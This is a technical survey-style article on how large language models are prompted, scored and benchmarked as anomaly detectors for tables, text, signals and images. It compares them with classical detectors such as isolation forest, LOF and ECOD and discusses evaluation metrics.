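# Large language models as anomaly detectors: how they are prompted, how they are tested, and where they fail

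## What counts as an anomaly, and how detectors are scored

Anomaly detection is the task of finding items in a dataset that depart from what is normal for that dataset. The items can be card payments, patient records, pump readings, photographs of parts on a production line, or lines in a server log. Statisticians were writing formal definitions of "discordant observations" in the nineteenth century, and the field has since produced many algorithms, some called outlier detection or novelty detection. Most of them take a table of numbers, estimate where the bulk of the rows lie, and give high scores to rows that lie elsewhere.

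With a large language model, a user can instead paste the data into a prompt, describe the setting and ask which items look wrong. Vision-language models accept pictures in the same way. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2025) sorts these methods by the role that the language model plays in them. Because the model's training text covers heart rates, invoices and error messages, the model can use knowledge that the data does not contain. Results differ on whether this makes it a better detector than an isolation forest, an algorithm from 2008 that runs on a laptop. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare different things under the same name.

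### Statistical anomalies, semantic anomalies and policy violations

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, an item x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal items and τ is some small threshold. Specifying p⁺ is the hard part, because somebody has to decide what normal means and then, in most applications, estimate p⁺ from a limited sample.

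A statistical anomaly is an item that is improbable given the distribution of the other data. For example, a card payment of 9,000 euros is anomalous on an account whose other payments are all below 100 euros. Finding it requires no knowledge of what a payment is. Some items are improbable only in context. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is ordinary in the Antarctic but anomalous in the Amazon rainforest. Other items are improbable only because of how their values combine. A height of 1.90 metres is unremarkable in an adult, and so is a weight of 45 kilograms, but hardly anybody has both. In all these cases the evidence is in the data, provided that the table includes the relevant columns, such as place or height.

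A semantic anomaly is wrong because of its meaning, even if its values are not rare. The standard example is a photograph of a dog in a collection of cats. Ruff and colleagues note that a white cat can be closer to a white dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats, so an algorithm that compares raw pixels may well pick the wrong animal. Tables have the same problem. *ReTabAD* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an adult with a resting heart rate of 200 beats per minute. A reader who has the column's name and unit recognises a medical emergency. If the column is rescaled and its name dropped, the reader can tell only that the number is unusually high.

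Whether something counts as an anomaly also depends on what the detector is for. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, give the example of a picture of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The picture is anomalous for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises objects would be wrong to flag it, because the bed itself is normal. They conclude that anomaly detection without a stated context is too broad a problem to be very meaningful.

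A policy violation is an item that breaks a written rule, however common such items are. Suppose a company caps meal claims at 40 euros and a third of the staff claim more. Those claims are all violations, even though they are not unusual. Ruff and colleagues allow for this case when they remark that normality can be "user-specified", as it is in law, but their review is about cases where nobody has written the rule down.

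An algorithm working from the data alone can detect only statistical anomalies. It can detect a semantic anomaly, such as a dog among cats, if something first converts meaning into numbers that place dogs far from cats. The dog is then a statistical anomaly in the new space, but the conversion depends on knowledge from outside the collection. The algorithm can't detect a policy violation unless the violation is also rare.

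In *ADBench* (2022), the largest comparison of detectors for tables, Han, Hu and colleagues tested how much the algorithms depend on anomalies being rare. They copied the anomalies in their data up to six times and ran everything again. Although the copies were as anomalous as the originals, the detectors that work without labels lost a median of 16.43% of their AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal items. Methods trained with labels barely changed (a median of −0.05% with some labels and +0.13% with all of them). An expense rule that a third of the staff ignore is a far worse case for detectors that rely on rarity than anomalies copied six times.

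### How classical detectors compute a score

Here, a classical detector is an unsupervised algorithm that fits a model to data without labels marking which items are anomalous. It usually gives each item an anomaly score, which ranks items from most normal to most anomalous, and the user chooses the cutoff. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues argued in *LOF* (2000) for giving every object a degree of being an outlier, when work on outliers still classified each object as either an outlier or not.

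**Isolation forest** is the detector that papers on language models most need to beat. It rests on the observation that a few random cuts are enough to separate an odd point from the rest. The algorithm draws a random subsample of n rows and picks a column at random. It then picks a random value between that column's minimum and maximum, and splits the rows into those below and those above. It repeats this within each part until every row stands alone or a depth limit stops it. The result is a tree, and the path length h(x) of a row x is the number of splits between the top of the tree and the place where x ends up. The algorithm grows many such trees, averages the path lengths and computes

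s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n,

where E[h(x)] is the average path length and H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The term c(n) is the average path length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree with n entries. Dividing by it makes scores from subsamples of different sizes comparable. A row of exactly average depth scores 0.5, and shorter paths push the score towards 1.

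Four payments of 1, 2, 3 and 10 euros illustrate how an isolation forest works. The first cut falls at random between 1 and 10, and with probability 7/9 it lands between 3 and 10, which isolates the 10 immediately. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) states and re-proves an exact formula for the average path length in a single column over infinitely many full-depth trees. The formula gives an average path of 1.24 splits for the 10-euro payment and 2.88 for the 2-euro payment. With c(4) = 2.17, their scores are 0.67 and 0.40.

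Isolation forest has known flaws. Each cut uses a single column, which creates artefacts in the scores when the data lie at an angle to the columns, and the scores vary somewhat with the random seed. Szalai and Horváth replace the random cuts with a fixed calculation on distances between points and report accuracy comparable to that of isolation forest. Their paper dates from October 2026, so new detectors are still being compared with isolation forest eighteen years after its publication.

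**Nearest-neighbour detectors** score each row by its distance to the k-th closest other row, where the user sets k. With k = 1, the payment of 10 euros scores 7 and the other three score 1. Distances depend on units, so a column with a wide range can dominate the scores unless the user rescales the table first.

**Local outlier factor (LOF)** accounts for some regions being naturally sparse. A house half a kilometre from its nearest neighbour is ordinary in farmland but very odd in a city centre. LOF estimates the density around each point from the distances to its k nearest neighbours, then divides the average density around those neighbours by the density around the point itself. A value near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. A value of 3 means the neighbours' surroundings are, on average, three times as dense as the point's.

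**The one-class SVM** (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999, *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*) learns a function that is positive on a "simple" region of the space and negative everywhere else. The user chooses in advance the probability that a new point from the same source should fall outside the region. The function is a weighted sum of similarities to a few of the training points, so the region's boundary can curve. The function's value at a new point is that point's score.

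**ECOD** (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the simplest to compute by hand. It treats each column separately. For a given row and column, the left tail is the share of the column's values no larger than the row's own, and the right tail is the share no smaller. ECOD takes the negative logarithm of these shares and adds them up across columns in three ways: using only left tails, using only right tails, and using the left tail for columns skewed to the left and the right tail for the others. The largest of the three sums is the row's score. A row that is extreme in several columns gets a high score, and the user can see which columns contributed.

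ECOD gives the largest and smallest of the four payments the same score. A quarter of the values are 10 or larger, so the payment of 10 euros scores −ln(1/4), or 1.39. A quarter are 1 or smaller, so the payment of 1 euro also scores 1.39. The tails depend only on the order of the values, so the score would be the same if the 10 were 10,000. Such ties matter less with many rows and columns. A deeper limitation is that ECOD adds up the column scores, which assumes that the columns are independent. The adult of 1.90 metres and 45 kilograms is moderately far out in both columns, but ECOD cannot detect that the two values do not belong together. It is very fast, however. Li and colleagues report that it can process a million rows and 10,000 columns in two hours on an ordinary laptop.

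Li and colleagues also reported that ECOD ranked first against 11 other detectors on 30 datasets. A few months later, Han and colleagues, two of whom had worked on ECOD, ran 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets and found none that was statistically better than the rest. Performance depended on how well the algorithm suited the type of anomaly. To test this, they removed the original anomalies from real tables, fitted a generator to the normal rows, and produced new anomalies of a known type.

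| Synthetic anomaly | How it differs from the normal rows | Best unsupervised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same centres, covariance five times as large | LOF |
| Global | Uniform random values over each column's range, with both limits multiplied by 1.1 | Nearest neighbours |
| Dependency | Relations between the columns removed | Nearest neighbours |
| Clustered | Centres multiplied by five | One-class SVM |

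LOF, which did best on local anomalies, did poorly on clustered ones, because they sit close together and so each appears to have plenty of neighbors. When a paper reports that a language model beat a single classical detector on a handful of tables, the result is therefore weak evidence. Another detector might have won on the same tables, and nobody could have predicted which one.

Deep detectors use a neural network to turn images, text or signals into features. Methods based on distance, density or boundaries work better on these learned features than on raw values. The gain is doubtful for tabular data. In ADBench, the unsupervised deep methods DeepSVDD and DAGMM performed worse than the older algorithms, and Han and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tuning deep methods without labels.

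ADBench is also the name of a collection of 57 datasets, which most later comparisons on tables draw from. Of these, 47 already existed, and Han and colleagues made the other ten by running images and texts through pretrained networks and keeping the resulting numbers. Its sources include ODDS (Outlier Detection DataSets), an older online library that earlier studies had used heavily. Both collections served algorithms that take only numbers. Yoon and colleagues object that converting tables for such algorithms usually replaces categories with arbitrary codes and leaves out what the columns mean, which removes information a language model could use.

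### What each test setting gives the detector

The same algorithm can do well or badly on the same data depending on what it receives beforehand. In the one-class setting, the detector trains only on normal examples and is then tested on a mixture of normal examples and anomalies. This makes the task easier, because someone has already removed the anomalies from the training data. In the batch setting, the detector receives a single unlabelled dataset and must find the anomalies in it, even though they distort its estimate of what is normal. Ruff and colleagues describe such a dataset as a mixture of (1 − η) parts normal data and η parts anomalies. The larger η is, the further the anomalies shift the detector's boundary from where it should be. In the zero-shot setting, a language model receives a prompt with no labelled examples and has no training specific to the task, so it relies on its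 general training and the information in the prompt.

Some methods are designed for one setting. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, an older documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the one-class SVM as strictly a novelty detection method because its training data should contain no outliers. Many published protocols do not exactly match either setting. Han and colleagues fit each detector on 70% of the rows, including anomalies, and score the remaining 30%. The anomalies in the training data make this harder than the one-class setting, but it also differs from the batch setting because the detector is not fitted on the rows it scores.

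In the one-class setting, the choice of training examples can also convey part of a rule that the algorithm has no access to, because the person who selected the examples applied that rule. For instance, a 60-euro expense claim will stand out to a detector trained only on claims that respect the 40-euro cap, even in a company where a third of the staff claim that much.

Comparisons between language models and classical detectors often mix the settings, and the label "zero-shot" does not specify what information the model received. The prompt that Yoon and colleagues call zero-shot assigns the model the role of a domain expert, describes the dataset, explains each column and its unit, and states what the anomaly label stands for. It also lists a normal range for every column, computed from the training data. For a dataset of fetal heart recordings, for example, it gives the normal range of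 the baseline heart rate as 118 to 146 beats per minute. The name is defensible because nobody adjusted the model's weights, but the model still receives a summary of the training set. The model also receives a description of the anomalies as the suspect or pathological recordings, which an isolation forest could not use.

The same issue is more serious for few-shot prompts, which include a handful of examples, if some of those examples are labelled anomalies. In ADBench, labels for 1% of the anomalies were enough for most of the semi-supervised methods (those that learn from a few labels and much unlabelled data) to outperform the best unsupervised detector. A prompt with labelled anomalies therefore has an advantage unrelated to language, and the fair comparison is with a semi-supervised method given the same labels.

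An unequal comparison can still help a hospital decide which tool to install. The hospital will use all the information it has, so if only the language model can take in the column descriptions, that is an advantage. But drawing conclusions about the model's reasoning requires testing every detector on the same rows with the same labels, and also running the language model without the descriptions to measure how much of the gain came from them.

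### Precision, recall and the base rate

Once a threshold turns scores into alerts, four counts describe the outcome: true positives (anomalies that raise an alert), false positives (normal items that raise one), false negatives (anomalies that raise no alert) and true negatives (normal items that raise none). Three common measures are calculated from these counts.

- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
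- Recall is the share of anomalies that raise an alert: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low whenever either of them is low.

How good these numbers look depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that are truly anomalous. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are anomalies, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the normal items. It then raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

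| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alerts, 90 are real, so precision is about 15% and roughly five out of six alerts are false. F1 is 0.26. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 95%, but this overstates the detector's performance, because a program that never raised an alert would reach 99%.

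AUROC, the most common measure in this literature, does not reflect the problem. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate (the share of normal items that raise an alert) as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Equivalently, it is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Each axis of the curve measures a share of one class, such as 90% of the anomalies or 5% of the normal items, and neither share changes when anomalies become rarer.

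If the detector in the example outputs only alert or no alert, its AUROC is 0.925 however common anomalies are, but its precision falls as anomalies become rarer. Among 10,000 items of which half are anomalies, it raises 4,500 true alerts and 250 false ones, for a precision of 95%. With only 10 anomalies in the 10,000, it raises 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones, for a precision below 2%.

A detector can have a high AUROC even if its top-ranked alerts are wrong. If it ranks 100 normal items first, then all 100 anomalies, then the other 9,800 normal items, an anomaly outranks a random normal item 99% of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.99, even though the first 100 alerts are all false.

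The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects this. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The area is usually estimated by average precision, which sums the precision at each threshold, weighted by the increase in recall since the previous one. For the detector with 100 false alerts at the top, it is 0.31. Ahmed and Courville chose not to report AUROC because anomalies in their tests, as in most uses, are both rare and the thing people care about, and AUROC then overstates performance.

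AUPRC is harder to compare across datasets than AUROC. A detector that ranks items at random scores about 0.5 in AUROC on any dataset, but its AUPRC is roughly the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore thirty times the chance level when 1% of the items are anomalous, but below chance when 40% are. Readers need to know the base rates to average AUPRC over datasets or compare it between papers. AUROC is often good enough for deciding which of two detectors ranks better on the same data, and Han and colleagues, who computed both measures, found similar results with each. But AUROC is a poor guide to how many false alerts a user will have to read.

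F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, so an author who uses the test labels to pick the threshold will report a better score than a user can expect. Papers on time series sometimes raise the score further by "point-adjusting" it, which means crediting a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags a single moment inside it.

Benchmark designers choose the base rate, and benchmarks tend to have a higher proportion of anomalies than real-world data. Han and colleagues kept datasets in which up to 40% of the rows are anomalous. The detector from the table above would have a precision of 92% at that rate, compared with 15% at the 1% rate in the worked example.

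## How a language model is made to give an anomaly score

A classical detector outputs a number for every row, but a language model outputs text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so the user has to choose how to get an anomaly score from it. The simplest option is to have the model write the score. Another is to ask the model which items are abnormal and count the answers. Other methods compute the score from the model's forecasts, token probabilities or internal representation of the item, without asking it for a judgement.

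### Asking for a score on one item

The user describes what is normal, adds one item and asks the model how anomalous it is. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) wrote such a prompt for news articles, film reviews and text messages in *AD-LLM*. The prompt lists the names of the normal categories, such as sports and business, defines an anomaly as a text that fits none of them, and ends with a request for a score between 0 and 1. A second version also names the anomalous category, which makes the task much closer to ordinary classification.

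The model has to reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that a program can read. The first field is a reason of one to three sentences, and the second is the score. The order matters because a language model generates each token from the tokens before it, so the score can depend on the reason only if the reason comes first. When the score came first, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, gave every text a 0. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are much larger, did not have this problem.

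The weak point is the score, which the model writes as text and which isn't a measurement of anything. Yang and colleagues warn that training on human feedback can make models overconfident. Their prompt is also ambiguous, because it asks for higher scores when the model is "highly confident in your decision" and lower scores when it is uncertain or considers the text normal. An obviously normal text could therefore get a 1 under the first instruction and a 0 under the second. Scores can also tie, since the model can give 0.9 to hundreds of items.

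If the provider reveals token probabilities, the user can instead ask a yes-or-no question and use p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) as the score. This score is finer-grained but not necessarily better calibrated.

With either kind of score, the model receives one item at a time. It can't identify a payment of 9,000 euros as unusual for an account unless the prompt describes the account's other payments. For tables, Yoon and colleagues provided this context by including normal ranges in their prompts.

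### Showing a batch and asking which items are abnormal

In the batch setting, the other items in the batch show what is normal. *Anomaly Detection of Tabular Data Using LLMs* (Aodong Li et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for numerical tables. The first step is to serialize the data, or write it as text.

1. Take one column and write each value as a short sentence with its row number: "Data 1 is 152. Data 2 is 158." Round values to two decimals.
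2. Add the question: "Abnormal data are different from the majority. Which data are abnormal?" A separate instruction tells the model to answer with row numbers only.
3. Extract the row numbers from the reply.
4. Repeat for every column. A row's score is the number of columns in which the model named it.

In symbols, the score of row i in a table with K columns is

s(i) = 1[i ∈ Y₁] + 1[i ∈ Y₂] + … + 1[i ∈ Y_K],

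where Y_k is the set of rows that the model names for column k, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The invented table below describes eight adults. The person in row 4 has a resting pulse of 140. The person in row 8 is 187 cm tall and weighs 52 kg. That height and weight are each ordinary, since the person in row 7 is taller and the person in row 1 is lighter, but together they give an implausible body-mass index of less than 15.

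| Row | Height (cm) | Weight (kg) | Resting pulse | Columns in which the model names the row | ECOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 47 | 71 | 0 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 158 | 53 | 64 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 164 | 59 | 75 | 0 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 169 | 66 | 140 | 1 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 175 | 74 | 62 | 0 | 2.84 |
| 6 | 183 | 84 | 70 | 0 | 3.06 |
| 7 | 191 | 93 | 66 | 0 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 187 | 52 | 68 | 0 | 2.21 |

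The fifth column assumes that the model answers each question perfectly. The heights and weights are both evenly spread, so the model flags no row for either, but it flags row 4 for pulse. Row 8 scores 0, like the six ordinary rows, and a better model would not change that, because no single prompt contains both its height and its weight. The AUROC is 0.75 because row 4 outranks all six ordinary rows and row 8 ties with them.

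ECOD, which also treats each column separately, does even worse, giving row 8 the lowest score in the table. The row's large height counts towards the sum of right tails, and its low weight counts towards the sum of left tails. The third sum uses the tail on the side of each column's skew. It could have combined the two values if the heights had been skewed to the right and the weights to the left, but here the heights are skewed to the left and the weights to the right. Li and colleagues, who designed ECOD, left relations between columns to future work.

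Counting columns also makes the scores coarse. With K columns, a row's score is a whole number from 0 to K, so there are only K + 1 possible scores. Aodong Li and colleagues tested batches of 150 rows with at most ten columns. That allows at most eleven scores, so at least 14 rows in each batch must have the same score.

They tried giving the model whole rows, but the results got worse. They suggest that the models could not distinguish a row of values from an unordered set of numbers. Their prompts also omit the column names. The model receives "Data 4 is 140" with no indication that 140 is a pulse, so it can't use information about pulses from its training.

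### Replies that a program cannot read

A score computed from replies depends on how well a program reads them. Aodong Li and colleagues report that Llama 2, an open model from 2023, sometimes paired row numbers with the wrong values, invented row numbers beyond the end of the batch, or listed every row as abnormal. A program can discard an invented row, such as row 163 in a batch of 150. If the model names every row for one column, each score rises by 1 and the ranking stays the same, so that column contributes nothing. Wrong pairings do more harm, because a reply that names row 5 when the odd value is in row 4 looks valid and adds the point to the wrong row.

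The program that extracts the answer from the model's reply can also introduce errors. The script that Aodong Li and colleagues published collects the whole numbers in a reply, but returns an empty list if the reply contains the word "no". It would treat "Data 4, no others" as a batch with no anomalies, and it would extract 2, 4 and 7 from "2 rows are abnormal: 4 and 7".

Similar problems arise with signals. *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?* (Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SigLLM, a system with two pipelines, one of which asks the model directly for the anomalies in a stretch of signal. GPT-3.5 often gave positions beyond the end of the sequence, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave values where the prompt asked for positions. SigLLM therefore asks both models for values and looks up the positions afterwards. When values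 repeat, this can mark normal points as anomalies. If the model returns the value 2, the program marks every 2 in the window, including those that are normal in context.

They also asked the model ten times about each window and kept only the positions that appeared in a minimum share of the replies. Since the windows overlap, they also required a position to be flagged in a minimum share of windows. Repeating the question also turns yes-or-no answers into a graded score between 0 and 1, which is the share of replies that flag an item.

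Constrained output is a more thorough remedy. At each step, software sets the probability of every token that would break a given pattern to zero, so the model can only produce replies that fit. Aodong Li and colleagues allowed only sentences of the form "Data 3, 5 are abnormal." or "All data are normal." They found that the answers were good only when the pattern consisted of complete, grammatical sentences. A reply that fits the pattern can still be wrong. Their pattern accepts any whole number, so even the invented row 163 would pass, and they still had to filter such rows out. A stricter pattern could allow only the row numbers in the batch, but the model could still pick the wrong ones.

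Sometimes a model returns no usable reply. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 sometimes repeated a sentence until it ran out of tokens, that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes returned broken JSON, and that OpenAI's safety filters blocked some of GPT-4o's replies on politically sensitive topics. On 19,227 New York Times articles, Llama 3.1 failed 299 times with one version of the prompt and 898 times with the other, although the two versions differ little in wording. Yang and colleagues left the failed items out of their results, which makes the detector look better than it is if anomalous texts are more likely to cause failures. A company screening messages would still have to handle such items.

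### Examples, reasoning and retrieved material in the prompt

Few-shot examples usually go between the task description and the item to judge. If they are all normal, they serve the same purpose as the training data in the one-class setting. But examples can confuse a model. Alnegheimish and colleagues tried a prompt that gave two signals with the positions of their anomalies, then a third signal for which the model had to supply the positions. Some replies listed positions, but others stated that the prompt already contained the third answer or only commented on the series' length.

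Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt in *AD-LLM* lists four steps: read the text, compare it with each category, decide which category fits best, and assign a score.

Aodong Li and colleagues considered reasoning in text too hard for columns of numbers. The model would have to calculate a mean and a standard deviation itself, and a rule such as "flag anything more than two standard deviations out" fails when the normal values form several clusters. The researchers instead fine-tuned the weaker models, continuing their training on 5,000 invented batches that came with the correct answers but no intermediate steps. Half of the batches contained numbers, with normal values drawn from a narrow bell curve and anomalies from one ten times as wide. The other half contained categories. A model that can run code avoids the arithmetic,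 but it may simply run a classical detector. When Alnegheimish and colleagues asked for the anomalies in a series without further instructions, some replies consisted of Python code that called an isolation forest.

In retrieval, a search program compares the new item with a store of earlier items or documents and copies the closest matches into the prompt before the model receives it. For an expense claim, these might be the relevant paragraph of the company's rules and a few similar past claims. Yang and colleagues mention retrieval only as a direction for future work. A particular risk in anomaly detection is that, if nobody has checked the store, the closest matches to a fraudulent claim may be earlier frauds that went unnoticed. The prompt would then present them as evidence that the claim is normal.

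### Forecasting a signal and scoring the error

SigLLM's second pipeline uses the model to forecast a series of numbers, without mentioning anomalies, and gives a high score to observations far from the forecast. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and continuing a series of numbers is a form of that task.

The pipeline first subtracts the signal's minimum, so that no value needs a minus sign. It then rounds the values and drops the decimal point, which turns 0.2437 and 0.3087 into 244 and 309. The model receives a window of 140 values and continues the series for another five. The window then moves on by one value, so most points receive five overlapping forecasts, and the pipeline takes their median. It also samples ten continuations per window and combines them, for example by taking the median again. The error at time t is

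e(t) = |x(t) − x̂(t)|,

where x(t) is the observed value and x̂(t) the forecast. Squaring the difference is an alternative that gives more weight to large errors. The pipeline can then smooth the errors with a moving average. Finally, it flags those that lie more than four standard deviations from the mean error in a surrounding stretch one third as long as the whole series.

Each step can go wrong. GPT's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits 234595678 into 234, 595 and 678. Earlier work on forecasting found that such chunks make numerical patterns harder to learn, so Alnegheimish and colleagues put spaces between the digits for GPT. Mistral's tokenizer already separates digits, and Mistral did better without the spaces. Windows of 140 values were sometimes too short for the model to pick up a slow trend, so the forecasts drifted away from a normal signal. Smoothing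 suppresses noise but flattens a spike that lasts a single step.

A long anomaly can go undetected in two ways. Once it fills the window, the model may continue it as though it were normal, so the errors shrink. If the errors stay large, they raise the mean and standard deviation used to set the threshold. For example, suppose the errors are constant during the anomaly and zero elsewhere, and the anomaly takes up a fraction f of the stretch. The errors during the anomaly are then √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds the threshold of four only if f is below 1/17, so an anomaly that takes up more than about 6% of the stretch would never raise an alert.

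The method is also slow. A signal of 1,500 values needs about 1,360 windows, or 13,600 sampled continuations.

### Scoring a row by its probability

Forecasting uses the model's guess at the next values. Tsai, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *AnoLLM*, use the probabilities behind such guesses and apply them to whole table rows. They write each normal row as a sentence, such as "height is 1.2, weight is 1.3", and fine-tune a small language model to predict these sentences token by token. They shuffle the columns at every training step so that the model does not come to depend on their order. To score a new row, they write it out in r different column orders (they use 21), add up the negative logarithms of the token probabilities for each order, and average the sums:

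score(x) = (1/r) Σⱼ Σₖ −log p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁).

Here j runs over the r column orders, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of row x written in the j-th order. Less probable rows get higher scores.

Before any of this, Tsai and colleagues put the numbers into bins. They replace each value x by

E(x) = (1/10) × round(10 × (x − m) / z),

where m and z are the column's mean and standard deviation in the training data. The result is the value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, to one decimal place. The reason for doing so is that the score is a sum over tokens. Every extra digit adds a term, so a weight recorded as 68.3271 would tend to look more anomalous than one recorded as 68. After binning, all numbers are short and most columns contain only a few dozen different values, which the model can learn as if they were categories.

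In the invented table, rows 1 to 3 and 5 to 7 are normal and can serve as training data, although a real application would need far more. Their binned heights and weights are nearly equal, for example −1.3 and −1.3 in row 1, 0.3 and 0.3 in row 5, and 1.5 and 1.5 in row 7. A model trained on many such rows would learn that a weight near 1.2 is likely after "height is 1.2". Row 8 becomes "height is 1.2, weight is −1.0, pulse is 0.0". Suppose the trained model gives this height a probability of 0.02 and this pulse a probability of 0.08. After this height, it gives a weight of 1.2 a probability of 0.10 and a weight of −1.0 a probability of 0.0001. The scores below use natural logarithms and leave out the column names, which would add about the same amount to every row's score.

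| | Height | Weight, given the height | Pulse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tall adult (weight 1.2) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Row 8 (weight −1.0) | 3.9 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 15.6 |

Row 8 now stands out, entirely because of its weight. If the two weights are equally common across the table, a method that looked at each column separately would give both rows the same score. With a perfect model, the column order wouldn't affect the score, because the probabilities would multiply to the same product in any order. A real model's estimates vary with the order, so Tsai and colleagues average over several orders.

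A long job description would get a high score merely for being long, so Tsai and colleagues divide the sum for each free-text column by its number of tokens. This also makes short anomalies harder to detect, because one sentence asking for bank details has little effect on the average over a 500-word advertisement.

The method works only if the user can adjust the model's weights and read its token probabilities. The training data must also be free of anomalies, or the model will learn to treat them as probable. The score measures improbability, so a rare but harmless place name also raises it. The fine-tuned model is therefore a statistical anomaly detector that can also read words and relate columns to each other.

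### Running a classical detector on embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a neural network computes from an item so that similar items get similar lists. The user embeds every text, fits a detector such as LOF or isolation forest to the lists, and uses the detector's score as the anomaly score. Yang and colleagues' baselines included two embedding models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, each combined with eight detectors. An embedding model generates no text, so parsing can't fail, and each item passes through the network only once.

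The disadvantage is that the user can't tell the detector which differences matter. An embedding reflects topic, tone, style and length at once. In one dataset in *AD-LLM*, positive film reviews are normal and negative ones are anomalies. If the embedding mostly reflects which film a review discusses, a negative review will lie among positive reviews of the same film, and no detector that relies on distance will find it.

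The score also depends on the detector's assumptions. ECOD looks for extreme values in each column, and Li and colleagues note that they did not design it for data in which an outlier can lie between several clusters. Normal news articles on sport, business and technology may well form such clusters.

### Comparing an item with normal references

To check a photograph of a product for defects, the user can show it to a vision-language model next to a picture of a flawless part and ask whether the product has a defect. The flawless part gives the model information it may lack, such as that a bracket with three screws should have four. The model can answer yes or no or write a score, or the user can repeat the question and use the share of answers that report a defect. These methods have the same weaknesses as they do for text.

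Comparing a picture of a part with a reference picture of a normal one can introduce errors. The two pictures may differ in lighting, camera angle or the position of the part, and the model has to ignore these differences while still noticing a scratch. A single reference also can't show how much normal parts vary. If the grain of wooden handles differs from piece to piece, a model shown one flawless handle may judge other flawless handles defective. More references help, but they lengthen the prompt.

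Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ICAD-LLM*, built the comparison with normal references into a trained model for signals, system logs and tables. Separate encoders turn each type of data into vectors of the same size. The model, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, receives an instruction, five normal items from the dataset and the item under test. It never writes an answer. The program takes one internal vector that summarises the references, h(R), and one that summarises the test item, h(x), and computes

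δ = (1 − cos(h(R), h(x))) / 2,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. In a test with between one and ten references, performance rose quickly up to five and slowly after that.

Training teaches the model to place normal items near their references and other items further away. (The printed loss function swaps the two similarities and would reward the opposite, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) Four fifths of these other items are normal items from a different dataset, and the rest are labelled anomalies from the same dataset. An isolation forest never receives such labels. When a dataset is left out of training, the only information the model has about it is the five references. ICAD-LLM handles three types of data with a single model, but its encoder for tables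 takes only numbers, cuts or pads every row to a fixed length, and discards the column names, so the model can't use what the columns mean.

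## Text benchmarks made by relabelling topic classes

Collections of text with verified anomalies are scarce, so researchers usually build benchmarks from classification datasets, such as news articles labelled by section. They treat one class as anomalous and the rest as normal. Han and colleagues did this in 2022 with two sets of reviews, treating the negative ones as anomalies. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (January 2026) still describes this relabelling as the standard protocol. The tests usually follow the one-class setting.

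### From news sections to anomalies

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) converted eight classification datasets in this way for *NLP-ADBench*. In AG News, a collection of short news items in four classes, "World" became the anomaly, while sports, business and science/technology stayed normal. In other datasets the anomaly is entertainment news, articles about food, spam, texts expressing fear, or negative reviews of films and businesses. They discarded most of the anomalous texts, so that anomalies make up 3% to 6% of each dataset. The share is higher in the test sets, roughly 10% to 17%, because 70% of the normal texts went into training and every anomaly went into the test set.

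Relabelling topic classes provides thousands of labelled anomalies with almost no extra work. But a report on an election in Peru counts as an anomaly only because the designers chose its class, not because it is abnormal in any ordinary sense. A detector therefore has to infer from the training texts which difference the designers had in mind.

The labels can also be doubtful. Yuangang Li and colleagues print two "World" anomalies from AG News, one reporting that US stocks should open modestly higher and the other that foreign investors are buying Indian shares. Most readers would file both under business, a normal class. If such items are common, even an excellent reader could not reach an AUROC near 1.

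### Trained detectors on embeddings

*NLP-ADBench* compares 19 algorithms. Sixteen pair one of eight detectors with embeddings from BERT or OpenAI, and three work on the text directly. LUNAR, a neural network that scores an item from its distances to its nearest neighbours, had the highest AUROC on five of the eight datasets when it used OpenAI embeddings. DATE, which learns to spot words that a program has swapped into a text, did best on both spam datasets. Spam messages often contain giveaway strings such as prize amounts and phone numbers, which suits a method that examines individual words.

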